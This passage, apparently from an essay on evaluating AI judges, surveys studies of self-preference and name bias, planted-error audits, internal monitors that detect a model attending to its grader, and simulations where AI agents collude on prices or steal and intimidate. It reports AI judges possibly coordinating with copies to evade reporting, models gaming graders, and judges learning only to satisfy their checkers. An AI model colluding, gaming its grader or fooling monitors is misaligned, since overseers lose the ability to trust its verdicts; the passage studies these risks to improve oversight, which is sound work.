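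Although neither case involved judges, both cast doubt on any remedy that relies on one AI judge reporting another, including Rahman's contract, which fails if the worker tells the monitor about the planted faults. Separating judges' memories and blocking messages between them would help, but may not be enough. If a judge and the AI it judges are copies of the same model, each may be able to predict what the other will do without communicating.

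### The same case with one detail changed

To test whether a famous author's name improves a paper's reviews, researchers had to show different versions to different people, because a reviewer who had read one version would remember it when reading another. An AI judge without memory of earlier reviews can read the same paper thousands of times as if it were new, so researchers can test the same judge on every version.

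In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. He kept each text the same and varied the name in its filename, using Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or no name. Each judge rated each combination of text and filename 152 times.

On average, the effects were small. GPT and Gemini marked texts with an AI's name 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than texts with Sergey's name or no name, while Claude marked them higher by a similar amount. The judges showed no consistent preference for their own model family. But the averages hid much larger effects on individual texts.

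| Extra points for the judge's own family's name over a rival's | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | 0.04 |
| Chess article | −0.02 | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

Claude's own name lowered the book extract's mark by more than half a point and raised the exam answer's by three-quarters of a point. For comparison, Claude's average marks for the texts it rated highest and lowest were only 1.9 points apart. An audit that reported only the name's average effect would have found almost no bias, although the name could have changed the result for a particular author.

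The test has weaknesses. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. In a different set-up for Claude and the exam answer, the advantage of Claude's name disappeared, and with an uploaded file it became a small disadvantage. A developer should therefore run such a test on the exact system it uses.

### Hiding whose work it is

The obvious response to such a bias is to remove the name. Software can keep it from the judge, just as Waites kept the source material from the Critic.

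*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why this could help. The researchers had ten models each choose 20 story ideas from a list of 200, so the judges saw each model's choices but none of its writing. When judges did not know who had made a selection, their preference for their own largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. The researchers then labelled selections as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. On a seven-point scale, selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them.

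Labels saying who wrote a passage can bias both human and AI evaluators, but the bias may be stronger in AI evaluators. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) swapped the labels on passages written by people and by AI. Both kinds of evaluator preferred passages labelled as human, but the swap changed the rate at which AI evaluators chose the AI passage by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for human evaluators.

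A text's style can still bias an AI judge when the author's name is hidden. In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts written by the three model families. With the names hidden, GPT and Gemini rated their own family's writing 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude rated its own 0.28 points lower. Blinding is easy and worth doing, but it works better against a bias towards names than against a bias towards familiar writing.

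### Thousands of known answers

Popov's first experiment used 10,944 ratings and cost about $36, or a third of a cent per rating. Reviewers in the *BMJ*'s trial of planted errors spent about two hours on each paper. Longer or harder cases would cost more, but a developer can still run far more tests than a journal can.

More tests make the result more precise. If a judge misses 5% of a certain kind of fault, a test with 100 planted faults could easily give a miss rate anywhere from 1% to 9%. With 10,000, the result would usually fall between 4.6% and 5.4%. The developer could then see which kinds of fault the judge misses and check whether a new version misses more. The faults must be different, since repeating the same one 10,000 times would measure only the judge's consistency.

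This makes planted errors a stronger remedy for AI judges than for people, unless the judge recognises the tests.

### Looking inside and replacing the judge

Bazerman and colleagues thought auditors were often unaware of their own bias, so asking them about it would not help. Researchers can look for some biases inside a model without asking it. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had not written about it.

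With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers went further and altered the internal activity associated with the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which is better evidence of the activity's influence than a correlation would be. But nobody knows how many cases such monitors miss, and an outside auditor needs the developer's permission to use them. Internal inspection could supplement back-checks, much as an unannounced visit supplements a review of the files, but it cannot yet replace them.

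If a test reveals a flaw, the developer can retrain or replace every copy at once. The benefit of training the *BMJ*'s reviewers soon faded, whereas a model does not forget its training while it sits unused. Retraining and dismissal are therefore stronger remedies for AI judges than for human evaluators. But retraining might only teach the judge to pass the test, leaving it just as biased elsewhere, and any replacement also needs fresh tests.

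### Do lessons from institutions transfer?

Some argue that institutions work because they do not depend on individuals being good or reliable. Waites argues that organisations have always had to deal with people who have limited attention, incomplete information and conflicting interests, and that they do so by dividing up the work, restricting access and having people check one another. A model that can read only so much text at once has similar limits, so the same methods should apply to it.

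The market simulation supports this view. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a system that checked the public results for signs of collusion and applied penalties under published rules. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. A written ban without enforcement did not reliably reduce collusion. The penalties could work without the models feeling shame or fear, because the models were instructed to make profits and the penalties made collusion less attractive.

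The opposing view is that many institutions rely on human motives and on differences between people. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of AI agents, all running on a Grok model, that could steal, intimidate and attack. When software blocked these actions, there were no crimes. When agents instead had to report crimes and the system punished offenders, one agent received 54 of the 57 punishments and kept offending. Across all agents, the median time between a punishment and the punished agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

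This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. The main offender was instructed to create conflict. The researchers roughly estimated that intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report lost the offender 210, but victims reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report led to punishment, the expected penalty was about 0.33 × 210, or 69 points, so an agent trying only to maximize points would have kept offending too. The other agents committed 11 crimes when the system could prove every report from its records, compared with 28 when it relied on witnesses, though their instructions also stated which system applied.

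Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the blocking system they tested, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. Still, their results are compatible with the market simulation. A penalty can work when it interferes with a goal the model already has from its instructions or training, and may do nothing otherwise. Blocking an action, hiding a name or repeating a measurement does not require the model to have a goal, so these remedies should transfer more easily than fines, reputations and career rules.

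Törnberg takes a middle position, treating lessons from human institutions as ideas to test. He proposes giving groups of AI agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. This comparison is easier to make with AI agents than with people, because two groups of human auditors are never identical.

Such an experiment on AI judges could resemble the Gujarat trial. One group would work without back-checks. A second would be told in its instructions that people will check a random share of its verdicts, and a third would be told the same and also trained with rewards based on those checks. The researchers would then plant new faults, including kinds that the checks had not covered. If the announcement alone made judges more accurate, this would support the view that institutions can influence models much as they influence people. If only the training helped, back-checks would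 still be useful for training judges, but not as a deterrent. If the improvement disappeared on the new kinds of fault, the judges would probably have learned to satisfy their checkers.

A second experiment could apply Højmark and colleagues' method to a judge. One copy would learn from invented documents that its grader rewards lenient verdicts while its developer wants accurate ones. Another copy would learn that the grader rewards accurate verdicts while the developer wants lenient ones. If both copies stayed accurate, rewarding accuracy in training would look much safer. If the first copy became lenient, its earlier accuracy would have depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

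Testing the dispute about independence requires a different comparison. Researchers could give the same documents, with the same planted faults, to a single judge, a team of copies of that judge with separate roles, and a team of equally accurate models from different developers. If the copies found nearly as many faults as the mixed team, and both found far more than the single judge, dividing up the work would matter more than using different models. If the copies did no better than the single judge, assigning them separate roles would not have made them independent.
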